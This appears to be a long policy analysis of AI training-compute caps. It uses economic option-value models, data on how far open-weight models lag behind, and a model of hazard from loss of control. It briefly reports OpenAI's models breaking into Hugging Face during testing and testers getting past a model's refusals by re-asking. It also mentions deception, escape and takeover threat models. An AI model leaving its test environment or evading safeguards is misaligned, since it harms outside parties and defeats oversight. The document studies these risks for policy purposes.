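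The test is lenient. Epoch refitted the index many times on random resamplings of the benchmark scores and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. When Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months. So four months is closer to when an open model might have caught up, and six to when it probably had.

Open models may lag closed ones by more than six months. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more to public ones, and that closed laboratories do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, compared public with private tests and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that correction applies to Epoch's main figure, the lag is closer to eight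 months than four.

AISI's July 2026 estimate of four to seven months covers only hacking ability. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with difficulty ranging from technically minded novice to expert, and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks. In one 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from November 2025, nearly seven months older.

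AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence, because it had few of them. The simulated networks also had no active defenders. In AISI's earlier tests, open models from January to September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months, so the gap seemed to be narrowing. Epoch's separate cyber index put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October 2026. The two tests are not directly comparable, but together they give little reason to expect the lag to vanish or grow much.

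Four to eight months is a short time for the parties to an international treaty to act. They would have to notice the danger, agree that it was real, lower the cap and enforce the new limit before someone finished training a comparable open model. If they took a year, such a model would already have been public for four to eight months. The lag is measured from the closed model's release, so governments would have more time if tests revealed the danger beforehand, and less if it became apparent only after months of public use.

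The size of the cut matters as well as its timing, because followers need much less computation than leaders. Epoch estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a figure it labels speculative. Less than six months later, Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.5, which scored almost as high on Epoch's index. Epoch thinks it took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth as much. Cutting a cap from 10^27 to 10^26 FLOP would not have hindered Kimi K2.5. To stop the followers, the parties would have to set the cap well below the level at which the danger first appeared.

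They would also have to make the cut soon after announcing it. Epoch estimates that training DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro took about 10^25 FLOP, which 10,000 H100s at full speed could perform in eleven or twelve days. Real training is slower, but a developer given two months' notice of a cut might still finish a run and publish the weights before it took effect.

### Partly irreversible harm in the two-period model

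The model so far has assumed that a high start fixes all of the harm. In practice a cut would prevent some of it, and adding two quantities to the model allows for this:

- λ is the share of the harm that becomes fixed in the first period, so that a later cut cannot prevent it.
- qH is the probability that, if the range between the caps is dangerous, the parties find out while the high cap holds.

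The parties are assumed to cut the cap whenever they get the bad news, though politics could easily prevent them. If the range is dangerous, they suffer the full loss D with probability 1 − qH and only λD with probability qH. Starting high is then worth

(1 − p)(b1 + b2) − pD[1 − (1 − λ)qH]

With the base values from the earlier example (p = 0.1, D = 100, b1 = 5 and b2 = 20), this becomes

22.5 − 10[1 − (1 − λ)qH]

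Suppose qH is 0.8, higher than the 0.5 used for learning under the low cap, on the assumption that people learn more about large models when they can train and use them. If λ is 1, nothing can be recalled, and starting high is worth 12.5, as before. If λ is 0.6, starting high is worth 15.7. Starting low is worth 13 in both cases, so the low cap is the better start only if λ is above about 0.94.

That is a demanding condition. With these numbers, the parties should start high if a later cut could prevent even a tenth of the harm, because the low cap was only 0.5 ahead and a small chance of correcting the mistake is enough to erase that advantage.

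The result changes quickly as the possible loss grows. The next table keeps qH at 0.8 and the chance of learning under the low cap at 0.5.

| Loss if dangerous (D) | Start low | Start high, λ = 0 | Start high, λ = 0.6 | Start high, λ = 1 | Start low if λ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 20.5 | 15.7 | 12.5 | 0.94 |
| 200 | 9 | 18.5 | 8.9 | 2.5 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 2.5 | −45.5 | −77.5 | any value |

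When D is 200, the low cap is better if about three-fifths of the harm cannot be undone. When D is above 675, the low cap is better even if a cut would undo all the harm, because there is a one-in-five chance that the bad news never arrives and the parties never make the cut. So someone arguing for the low cap needs to show that capabilities cannot be recalled if they think the danger is serious but limited, but not if they fear extinction.

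The chance of learning under the low cap matters too. If it were 0.8, the same as under the high cap, starting low would be worth 16 at the base values and the break-even λ would fall to 0.56. In general, as long as the parties would raise a low cap even if they learned nothing, starting low is better when

qpD − (1 − λ)qH·pD > (1 − p)b1

The first term is the expected harm that learning prevents under a low cap, and the second is the expected harm that a timely cut prevents under a high one. A low initial cap has to prevent enough extra harm to make up for the benefits it delays. If λ is 1, the second term disappears and the condition reduces to the one derived earlier.

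Nobody has estimated λ, but the routes of escape give some idea of how it behaves. One surviving copy can be enough, so each additional route raises the chance of escape. If, before any cut, there is a 50% chance that someone publishes a comparable model and, independently, a 30% chance that someone steals the original, the chance that neither happens is 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%. If either event makes all the harm irreversible and nothing else does, the expected value of λ is 0.65, which is higher than the probability of either event alone.

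Governments can also change λ directly. They could allow training up to a high cap but forbid publishing the weights of models above a much lower limit. If that reduced λ from 0.95 to 0.6, the value of starting high would rise from 12.9 to 15.7 at the base numbers, making it the better choice. This is probably the best alternative for someone who dislikes a low cap but accepts that published models cannot be withdrawn. It would not help if a model escaped, and it would help against theft only if laboratories also guarded their weights well.

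Some developers have begun to limit the release of model weights without a treaty. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability. Ding and Anderson also report that China's Ministry of Commerce has drafted an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks.

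### The reply that spread is not itself harm

Supporters of open models object that a capability can spread widely without doing much damage, because defenders get the same tools as attackers and institutions learn to cope. They add that the models that spread furthest tend to be weaker than the best closed ones. In the model's terms, adaptation makes λ smaller, because a capability may do less harm over time even if nobody can recall it. If defences work well enough from the start, D is smaller too.

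There is good evidence for parts of this reply. CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. This lag gives defenders a head start. Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release and gave it to selected organisations for defensive work. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosures of software vulnerabilities after Mythos, which it took as a sign that AI was finding them at scale. Later open-weight models cannot exploit the flaws that defenders have already found and repaired.

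Open models can be useful to defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the breach by OpenAI's models. ORF Middle East adds that American companies limit their most capable hacking models to a few hundred approved organisations, so most countries and businesses may realistically have to build their defences on open ones. If so, a rule against publishing weights would hurt some defenders as well as some attackers.

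The evidence of harm is also substantial, and most of it is recent. According to Ding and Anderson, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. This shows that criminals use open-weight models, but not how much damage they would have done without them.

An experiment that Epoch published on 29 October bears more directly on whether defences can keep up. When developers repair a flaw in open-source software such as the Firefox browser, the repair is often public before users receive the update, and anyone who can read it can work out what the flaw was. Epoch's researchers gave such repairs to GLM-5.3, which turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders have only the short gap between publishing a repair and delivering it to respond to such attacks,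 and the months of lag behind the frontier do not give them more time.

Safeguards in the published models were weak. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got round this by asking again a few times. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not block attacks at all.

Removing dangerous knowledge before publication seems more promising, since a user cannot simply switch it back on. Moonshot stripped hacking-related material from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports the company's own results, in which a test version trained without these precautions scored 90.5% at finding and exploiting flaws and the published version scored 81.0%. The precautions reduced the ability but left most of it in place,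 and buyers of a few chips could try to train the rest back in.

In October, a wave of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities, including some in widely used web software, became known as "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his view that open models pose little extra risk. He thought that the hacking risks of AI had begun to materialise, and he expects the rise in discovered vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. But he took reports of overworked emergency responders as a sign that the response system was working, because more people and money were going into repairs. Responders would also be overworked if the system were about to fail, so these reports cannot show whether it is working.

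Some defenders can also adapt much faster than others. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same Next Web article calls this overstated, because a hospital cannot adapt within a week as a ransomware gang can. Browser makers and large banks may adapt within months, whereas a hospital running old equipment may take years.

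Scher and colleagues reply more generally that some technologies, such as biological weapons, favour the attacker, so that even a well-prepared society cannot defend itself at a reasonable cost. They add that where defence would eventually win, as it may in computer security, attackers are likely to have the new ability for a period before defenders catch up. The evidence from 2026 fits this second claim quite well but neither supports nor refutes the first, because nobody has yet seen the kind of attack it concerns. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, treats such an event as a credible future possibility.

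Hacking is also a fairly easy test for the reply, because companies can repair software, restore data from backups and sometimes recover stolen money. Even a widely shared hacking model therefore does harm that is partly reversible. For someone who expects the next range of training to bring similar harms, λ is probably well below 0.94, and the base example favours starting with a high cap. Much less of the harm from an engineered pandemic or an AI system beyond human control could be repaired, and success at patching browsers is poor evidence about either. Anyone who expects such dangers should also use a much larger D, and with D at 1,000 the low cap is the better start however well defences adapt after a cut.

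## What can be learned under a low cap and what only larger training runs reveal

A low first cap gives people time, which is valuable only if they use it to learn. In the two-period model, q is the chance that the parties learn whether training above the low cap is dangerous, and act on it, before they decide whether to raise the cap. Most examples so far have assumed that q is 0.5, but a realistic value depends on where information about dangerous models comes from.

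### Waiting and scaling

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish two ways of learning about a technology. Learning by waiting happens as time passes while the technology's scale stays fixed. Learning by scaling, which economists call learning by doing, requires developing or using more of the technology. Waiting delays the gains from a technology that may turn out to be safe, while scaling risks irreversibly expanding one that may turn out to be dangerous.

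The two sources can also depend on each other. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that a side effect may appear only when a technology has been at a large scale for long enough, so neither a large but short trial nor a long but small one would reveal it. New information can change how people read older evidence. For example, researchers who see a large model deceive its testers may go back to a smaller model and recognise early signs of the same behaviour, which they had taken for random error.

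If most of the useful information comes from scaling, q, the chance of discovering the danger under a low cap, is small. In the base example, halving q from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts the value of starting low from 13 to 10.5. Starting high is still worth 12.5, so the parties should now start high. If the possible loss D is 200 instead of 100, starting low at q = 0.25 is worth 4.5, while starting high is worth 2.5 if the harm is fully irreversible. With the same 0.8 chance of discovering the danger under a high cap, starting low is better only if the share of the harm that a later cut cannot prevent exceeds about 0.88, up from 0.59 at q = 0.5. At a D of 1,000, starting low is better in every case.

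Economists who model AI regulation have made different assumptions about how learning happens. Koh and Sanguanmoo class *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), as a model of learning by waiting, and Joshua Gans's *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025) as a model of learning by doing. Learning by waiting gives a slow start a positive q, while learning by doing, taken to its limit, gives it a q of zero because a slow start then only postpones the discovery.

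Both of those papers are about how fast society adopts AI. If adoption shows that a product does harm, a government can sometimes withdraw it, but it cannot withdraw a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded. The papers' results may therefore not hold for a training cap, even if learning works the same way.

### When development produces the information

The same dispute arose over land. In Arrow and Fisher's 1974 model, information about the land's value arrives whether or not anyone develops it. In 1984 A. Myrick Freeman, and independently J. R. Miller and F. Lad, pointed out that some information comes only from developing. For example, an oil company does not know whether a structure under the seabed holds oil until it drills.

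Fisher and Hanemann replied to Freeman in their 1987 paper on quasi-option value. They call the original case independent learning and the new one dependent learning. Freeman had also argued that quasi-option value could be negative under independent learning, but they say he confused it with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. On dependent learning, they concede his main point that if only development can produce the information, the case for some development becomes stronger.

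How much land to develop depends on the information production function, which relates the amount of land developed to the amount learned. Freeman assumed an extreme version, in which leaving the land alone reveals nothing and developing any of it reveals everything.

Suppose developing the whole tract earns 1 now and later either earns or loses 10, with equal chances. Developing all of it at once is worth 1 on average. Leaving it all wild is worth 0 and provides no information. Under Freeman's assumption, a planner who develops 1% of the tract learns which outcome will occur, and then either develops the rest or stops. She expects 0.01 now, 5 from the good outcome and a loss of 0.05 from the bad one, or 4.96 in total. The best plan is therefore to develop a very small part and wait to decide on the rest, which is close to what Arrow and Fisher would have recommended.

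The advantage shrinks as learning requires developing more land. If the planner must develop half the tract to learn anything, the plan is worth 3, and if she must develop all of it, the plan's value falls back to 1. Dependent learning is therefore a reason to develop the smallest area that gives an answer, and to develop the whole tract only when no smaller area would.

Fisher and Hanemann thought that independent learning was usually the more relevant case. In most of the land decisions they had in mind, the main unknown was the value of the wild land, and biologists can study the medicinal uses of its plants without clearing it. Graham-Tomasi similarly distinguishes exploring for energy, which shows what more development would be worth, from harvesting timber whose value people already know. Cutting more trees is unlikely to teach much about the forest's other uses. In the published abstract,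 Fisher and Hanemann call the finding that quasi-option value is positive "surprisingly robust" to different assumptions about learning.

That defence is weaker for AI. The main unknown is what models above the cap would be like, which is closer to the oil under the seabed than to the plants in the forest. Anyone who relies on independent learning has to show that we can learn enough about models above the cap by studying those below it.

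In a 1993 paper, Graham-Tomasi accepts that dependent learning undermines the usual result, but adds that in many cases people learn more when they conserve more, which strengthens the result. For example, no one can study a forest after it has been cleared. An AI equivalent would be a cap that moved chips and researchers from building larger models to studying existing ones. A cap would not do this by itself, since a company barred from training a bigger model could use its chips to serve more customers.

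### What researchers could still study

Existing models are probably the most useful resource that would remain under a low cap, and MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep using them. If the rough extrapolation from GPT-4 is right, training the largest took about 10^27 FLOP, so researchers could investigate much of the range between caps of 10^24 and 10^27 without any new large run. They could test whether the models deceive, how well they write attacks, and whether safety training still works when users try hard to bypass it.

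Researchers could even modify the models a little. The draft permits further training of an existing model up to 10^23 FLOP, which would take sixteen H100s about ten weeks at full speed. That is enough for many experiments meant to bring out an ability that ordinary questions do not reveal.

Existing models cannot show what new algorithms would do with the same amount of compute. A model trained with next year's methods at 10^25 FLOP might be more dangerous than anything now running, and MIRI set its cap with a margin for this reason. Existing models also do not show what happens above 10^27 FLOP. Parties choosing between a cap near the current frontier and one a hundred times higher would have no models to study in the upper range, so they would depend much more heavily on scaling trends.

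Researchers could also learn from small training runs. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars. If cost rises in proportion to compute, a series of models at 10^21, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 would cost little more than that in total. The series could show which abilities grow smoothly with compute and which appear abruptly. But to predict how a model at 10^27 would perform, researchers would have to extend a trend covering three factors of ten by another three. Scaling laws predict a model's average error fairly well over such a range, but not its abilities. An ability missing from all four models might appear at 10^25 or never.

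Researchers could test their forecasts on existing large models. They could train the small series, predict what a model trained with 10^26 FLOP should be able to do, and compare the prediction with a real model of that size. If the method worked on models up to the frontier, they would have some reason to trust it a short way beyond. The test would be imperfect, since developers keep the data and methods behind their largest models secret, and people who already know the answer tend to build methods that produce it. But it would let researchers learn some things while the cap stays low that would otherwise require new large runs.

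More can also be learned about a model over time, even if the model does not change, because criminals take months to find uses for a published model and institutions take months to respond. A low cap would let governments observe this without a stronger model arriving partway through. Such arrivals currently make it hard to tell what effects any one model had.

### How much protection safety research buys

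Safety research can show whether larger models are dangerous, and it can also make them less dangerous. In the two-period model, q covers only the first effect. Koh and Sanguanmoo likewise treat time to reduce harm as a reason for going slowly that is separate from learning.

The model can include one more quantity, m, the chance that research during the first period makes a dangerous range safe before the parties raise the cap. In the base example with no learning, starting low and raising the cap anyway is worth 8 + 12m, which beats the 12.5 from starting high when m is above 0.375. If the parties also have a 0.25 chance of learning whether the range is still dangerous, m only has to be above about 0.21. Starting low can therefore be the better choice even when learning alone would not justify it.

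Nobody knows m. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (November 2026), treats this ignorance as the central problem of any attempt to slow AI. Gan models the period that starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. A laboratory divides a growing supply of compute among customers, research into stronger models, and safety research. The monthly hazard, or chance of an irreversible loss of control given that none has happened yet, is

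[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model, and speed is how fast F is rising. h(F) is the danger of having a model of that capability in operation, and k(F) is the danger of each step towards a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and every increase of about 0.69 in S halves the hazard. A pause removes the danger of further steps while it lasts, but not the danger of operating the models that already exist.

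Gan takes the scenario's main numbers from the AI Futures Project, which judged that this period would last 18 months at full speed with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The group also judged that a strict regime of safety assessments would cut that chance to about 40%. Gan models the regime as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates that, to produce this drop, each month of research at the usual level (5% of compute) must remove 8.3% of all later hazard. He inferred this figure from the group's judgement, and no one has measured it.

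At that productivity, a year of research at the usual level removes about 64% of later hazard. At half that productivity it removes about 40%, and at a quarter about 23%. If we treat those shares as rough values of m, a year under a low cap would be worth the delay in all three cases when q is 0.25, though only barely in the last, and in the first two when q is zero. These thresholds depend on every number in the example, but they show that the productivity of safety research can matter as much as q, and the debate over caps has no estimate of either.

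Gan then considers two promises a regulator could make. The first is to keep the hazard at or below 0.0492 a month, about 1.6% for each of three companies. The second is to delay no level of capability by more than a year, so that a rival does not take the lead. Without safety research, the hazard from merely operating the final model would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Reducing it to the ceiling takes about 5.8 halvings. With all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, or 17.2 months in total. The deadline allows 30 months, but if productivity is below 0.57 of the fitted value, that is too short and no policy can keep both promises.

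Of the policies he studies, the one most like a low cap followed by a high one has the laboratory put all its compute into safety for a year and then do the development it would have done at full speed. Because compute doubles every six months in the scenario, by then the laboratory needs only an eighth of its compute for that research instead of half, and it spends the rest on safety. This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. The chance of catastrophe is 8% at 0.69 and 2% at the fitted value, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario.

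Under the pause, customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of it in the first two. If the regulator could rule out safety research being less productive than the fitted value, a version with 7.5 months of learning would reduce the five-year loss to 4.1% and leave an 8% risk. Better evidence about safety research would therefore reduce the loss to customers and make a pause safer.

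The percentages depend on the scenario's pessimistic assumptions. Gan notes that Samotsvety Forecasting put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10%. Lower starting risks don't change his productivity thresholds, because he scales the ceiling down with them, but they make the gain from a year's delay much smaller. The scenario also assumes that compute keeps growing during the pause. If a treaty slowed chip production too, the laboratory would have less spare compute for safety afterwards.

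Slowing down can do harm if safety research produces nothing. In that case, in Gan's scenario, rules that limit research on stronger models to 7.7% of compute raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory takes as many dangerous steps as before but spends longer with each dangerous model.

### Learning first or learning later

The strongest argument for postponing a pause is that better models may make safety research much more productive. A month of work with next year's AI might achieve more than a year of work now. Knowledge about today's models may also be of little use for later ones. Both claims are plausible, and Gan gives the exact condition under which they justify waiting.

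He compares an earlier and a later pause of equal length. The later pause is better only if the extra protection it gives once it starts exceeds the protection the earlier pause would have given between the two start dates, plus any increase in the danger of standing still. That danger can be greater in a later pause because the model in operation is more capable. He ran this comparison for a 12-month pause in which the computers used for capability research switch to safety.

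| Productivity of safety research at the end of the period | Safety knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start the pause | Fall in chance of catastrophe, starting at once | Fall, starting in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times the start | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
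| Three times the start | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting for stronger models helps noticeably only in the last row, where research becomes more productive and early knowledge also fades. Even there, it gains 3.1 points over pausing at once. Tripling research productivity alone does not change the best time to start, because lasting knowledge protects every later model and most of the danger comes at the end.

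A limit on monthly hazard can make the best date to start a pause later. Under the assumptions of the last row and a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 meet both commitments. Earlier pauses yield too little lasting knowledge, and later ones start after the hazard has already passed the ceiling. At the original ceiling of 0.0492, no start date works, because even an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months.

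For a first cap, these results tend to favour restricting early, with two reservations. First, the scenario begins with an AI that can already do all of a software engineer's work, so someone who thinks today's models are far weaker could accept every row of the table and still think it is too soon to pause. Second, the comparison shows when to learn but not how much anyone would learn, and the table would be useless if productivity were zero.

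### Supervised runs above the cap

MIRI's draft invites exceptions to the cap for safety evaluations. A run allowed under such an exception would be like the planner's 1% of the land, a small step taken to learn what a larger one would do.

In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, the model of companies adopting AI, a pilot beats waiting only when what it teaches is worth more than it costs. The paper adds that advice to start small is incomplete unless the small start teaches something that carries over to the full system. A supervised run at 10^26 FLOP meets this second condition better than any experiment under the cap could, because it produces one of the models in question. It would still miss harms that need millions of users or several years to appear.

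The harm from a supervised run is harder to judge. Clearing 1% of a forest destroys about 1% of it, but training one dangerous model can cause a large share of the possible harm. Let r be the expected share of the loss D that the supervised run would cause if the range is dangerous. For instance, r is 0.1 if there is a one-in-ten chance that the model escapes and does all the harm. Suppose the run raises the chance of learning whether the range is dangerous from 0.25 to 0.8. In the base example, starting low with such a run is worth 8 + 8(1 − r), which beats starting high as long as r is below about 0.44. So supervised runs can make the low cap the better choice when we would learn too little from ordinary research.

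The limit on r is much stricter when D is 1,000. The low cap is then worth 4.5 without the run and 14.4 − 100r with it, so the run is worth allowing only if r is below about 0.1. When D is 10,000, r must be below about 0.01. The people who fear the largest losses most want a low cap, but they also have the most reason to refuse the run that could show whether they need the cap. They could accept the run only with very good containment, and the record of 2026 does not suggest that laboratories can provide this yet. A run that went only slightly past the largest model already tested might have a smaller chance of escape, but it would reveal less about the rest of the range.

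### What scaling has taught since 2023

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. Its signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they were confident of managing the risks. Koh and Sanguanmoo, who support limits on the speed of scaling in principle, write that in hindsight the call "seems premature". They argue that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm, and that people had learned a great deal about the benefits and dangers from continued scaling.

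Events later in 2026 support the second part of that remark more than the first. Koh and Sanguanmoo's version is dated 2 June, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face the next month. Until then, the idea that a model might leave a test and attack an outside company was mostly theoretical. The lesson was valuable, but OpenAI had not planned to learn it, and the break-in harmed a company that had not agreed to take part.

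Anthropic's Mythos Preview taught people that AI could find software flaws at scale. Defenders paid for that lesson with a heavier load of repairs.

In Epoch's experiment of 29 October, GLM-5.3 turned published software repairs into working attacks. The researchers did not train a large model, so a low cap adopted that morning would not have stopped them. But they could run the experiment only because someone had already trained and published GLM-5.3. Much of what appears to be learned by waiting is the delayed result of earlier scaling, so under a long freeze researchers would gradually have fewer new things to study.

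None of this shows that the signatories of 2023 were wrong to ask for a pause. If there is a 10% chance that the next range of training is dangerous, nine out of ten low caps will look premature afterwards, including those that were the best choice at the time. A fairer test is whether, on the evidence of 2023, the chance of danger was too small to justify the delay.

Past safe steps are also weak evidence, by themselves, about the next one. Frontier training compute has grown roughly a hundredfold since GPT-4, or two tenfold steps. Suppose someone had thought in 2023 that each of the next five tenfold steps had a 10% chance of being the one where catastrophe begins, with a 50% chance that none of them was. After two safe steps, the chance that catastrophe begins somewhere in the range has fallen from 50% to 37.5%. But the chance that it begins at the next step has risen from 10% to 12.5%,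 because two of the alternatives have been ruled out.

Someone who sees every scaling step as the same gamble with unknown odds would disagree, because each safe step is then evidence that the next will be safe. If all odds seemed equally likely at the start, the chance of disaster at the next step falls from a half to a third after one safe step and to a quarter after two. The disagreement is about whether the next model is another case of the same kind or the first with some new ability, such as running AI research unaided. Past scaling cannot settle this, though tests that look for early signs of the new ability might.

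## When the prospect of learning does not call for a lower cap

The two-period examples gave the parties a choice of only two caps. Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their result for choices like that, where a planner develops all of the land or none, or for benefits that rise in proportion to the amount developed. A real cap can take any value, and its benefits need not rise in proportion to it. In that case, the prospect of learning often still favours a lower first cap, but it can make no difference or even favour a higher one.

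### A cap that can take any value

Suppose, for illustration, that the parties measure a cap by the number of tenfold steps above 10^24 FLOP, so that level 1 is 10^25 and level 2 is 10^26. In the first period the best level is 2. In the second it will turn out to be 1 or 4, with equal probability. The loss in each period is half the square of the distance between the chosen level and the best one. Nobody can recall what developers have already released, so the cap cannot be lower in the second period than in the first.

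Parties who expect to learn nothing choose level 2 now and 2.5, the average, later. Parties who will learn the best level before they choose again should start at about 1.67, which is 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If they started at 2, bad news would leave them stuck one level too high, and starting slightly lower loses them very little in the first period. The prospect of learning still lowers the first cap, but only by a factor of about two. In the earlier examples it could move the cap by a factor of a thousand because no intermediate caps were available.

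Now suppose the best later level will be either 2.2 or 2.8. The average is the same and the news is still useful, but even the worse news would lead the parties to raise the cap. They should therefore start at 2 whether or not they expect to learn anything, and irreversibility does not affect that choice.

### Epstein's condition

In 1980 Larry Epstein worked out when better information lowers the first choice and when it raises it. Let b(x) be the first-period benefit of a cap at level x, and let ξ stand for the parties' beliefs when they choose again. J(x, ξ) is the most they can then expect from the later period. The best first level satisfies

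b′(x) + E[Jx(x, ξ)] = 0

Here b′(x) is the extra first-period benefit of a slightly higher cap, and Jx(x, ξ) is the higher cap's effect on the later period. E averages over all the news that might arrive.

Better information makes the parties' later beliefs more varied but leaves them the same on average. Spreading out the inputs to a concave function in this way lowers its average. So if Jx is concave in beliefs, better information reduces the second term, and the parties have to lower x to restore the balance. If Jx is convex in beliefs, the second term increases and they raise x. If it is neither, the direction depends on the problem.

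In the example, Jx is the smaller of zero and m − x, where m is the average of the possible best levels, given what the parties then believe. At level 2, m is 2.5 for parties who learn nothing, so Jx is zero. For parties who learn, m is 4 or 1, so Jx is zero or −1. Its average is −0.5, which is why these parties start lower.

Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, derives the same form for any concave benefits, as long as the first choice affects the later period only by setting a floor under it. Jx is then the smaller of zero and the expected later gain from going higher, so it is always concave in beliefs. This extends the 1974 result to a cap that can take any value. The result can still have no effect on the first cap, because Jx is zero whenever the parties would later want to stay at or above the first level. Only news that would make them want to go back below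 that level can lower the first cap.

### What going back below the first level means for AI

Since lowering a cap does not recall existing models, the floor in the example represents the capability already in circulation. The question is whether bad news would make governments wish that less of that capability existed.

Suppose the first cap is 10^27 FLOP and the largest existing models are at about that level. Researchers then discover that existing models are tolerable but that models trained with ten times as much compute would be dangerous. The governments would want to keep the cap at 10^27 FLOP. With a lower first cap, they would have given up benefits without preserving any option they now want to use.

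If researchers instead discover that models like those at the frontier are dangerous once many people have them, the governments would want to reverse their spread. A lower first cap would have helped by keeping more developers from training and publishing such models. But it could not have removed the ones that existed when the treaty began, so it preserves only the option of not adding more.

Developers can also pass the danger point under an unchanged cap as algorithms improve, and the parties would then want to go back. The faster algorithms improve, the further the first cap should be below the level that now looks safe.

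### When going back is possible at a cost

A government may be able to pay to undo some of the spread, for instance by compensating companies that withdraw a model. Mäler considers the case where each unit of reversal costs the same and finds that Jx is then neither concave nor convex, so better information can raise or lower the first choice.

In the example, suppose going back costs 0.5 per level. The best first-period level is 2, so parties who expect to learn nothing start there, while parties who expect to learn start at 1.75. Learning still lowers the first cap, but by less than before, because bad news now does less harm.

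Suppose instead that the first-period best level is 4, perhaps because the benefits of large models are pressing. Parties who expect to learn nothing start at 3.5, because they know they will later retreat towards the average of 2.5 and lose 0.5 for every extra level. Parties who expect to learn have an even chance of discovering that 4 is right and that they need not retreat. Their expected loss from each extra level is therefore only 0.25, so they start higher, at 3.75.

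A government that starts high and fully expects to cut back later is in this second position, and for it the prospect of learning is a reason to start higher still. (Mäler's theorem as printed has learning raise a small first choice and lower a large one. This example meets its assumptions and gives the opposite order.)

The same paper covers the case in which nobody knows whether a change is reversible. The best first level then lies between the levels for a reversible and an irreversible change, and it falls as irreversibility becomes more likely. In the original example, the best first level is 2 if going back is certain to be free, 1.8 if there is a 50% chance that it is impossible, and 1.67 if it is certain to be impossible.

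### Harm that builds up, and attitudes to risk

In the cases so far, the first level affects the later period only by restricting or taxing later choices. But greenhouse gases accumulate, so emissions today make the later climate worse whatever later governments decide. In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed that even the simplest model of warming satisfies neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem does not determine whether expecting to learn calls for lower emissions now. They derived a different sufficient condition for the irreversibility effect.

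Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found the exact condition for one model of this kind. People consume a product in two periods, and the damage in the second period is proportional to their total consumption, after some decay. Nobody yet knows the damage per unit. At first the model includes no irreversibility.

Learning then has two opposite effects on consumption in the first period. Better information lets people match later consumption to the actual danger, so they expect to be better off and worry less about consuming now. But it also makes their later exposure more variable, because they will consume a lot after good news and little after bad. Prudent people respond to this added risk by consuming less today, much as they would save more if their future income became less certain.

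Write v for the utility, or satisfaction, that people get in the second period. Its curvature gives two measures:

- risk aversion, A = −v″/v′
- prudence, P = −v‴/v″

If the unknown damage can take only two values, or the risk is small, better information lowers first-period consumption when P is greater than 2A at every level of wealth, and raises it when P is less than 2A at every level. The same rule holds for a common family of utility functions that includes those with constant relative risk aversion, where people judge gains and losses in proportion to their wealth. With relative risk aversion γ, A is γ/w and P is (γ + 1)/w at wealth w, so P exceeds 2A only when γ is below 1. For utility functions outside the family, better information lowers first-period consumption under some risks and raises it under others.

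One of their numerical cases has people start each period with 100 units. Each unit consumed later does either 1.15 or 0.8 units of damage, with equal chances, and 90% of first-period consumption still does damage in the second period. With γ = 1, and no constraint on later choices, the best first-period consumption c satisfies

1/(100 + c) = 0.9/(100 − 0.9c)

so c is about 5.6. The equation contains nothing about the news people will receive, and learning has no effect. With γ = 2 the condition becomes

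1/(100 + c)² = 0.9g/(100 − 0.9c)²

and information enters through g. If people will learn nothing, g is 0.995 and c is 2.9. If they will receive a message that shifts the odds of high damage from 50% to either 70% or 30%, g falls to 0.954 and c rises to 4.0. A more cautious society thus consumes more of a possibly harmful product because it expects to learn.

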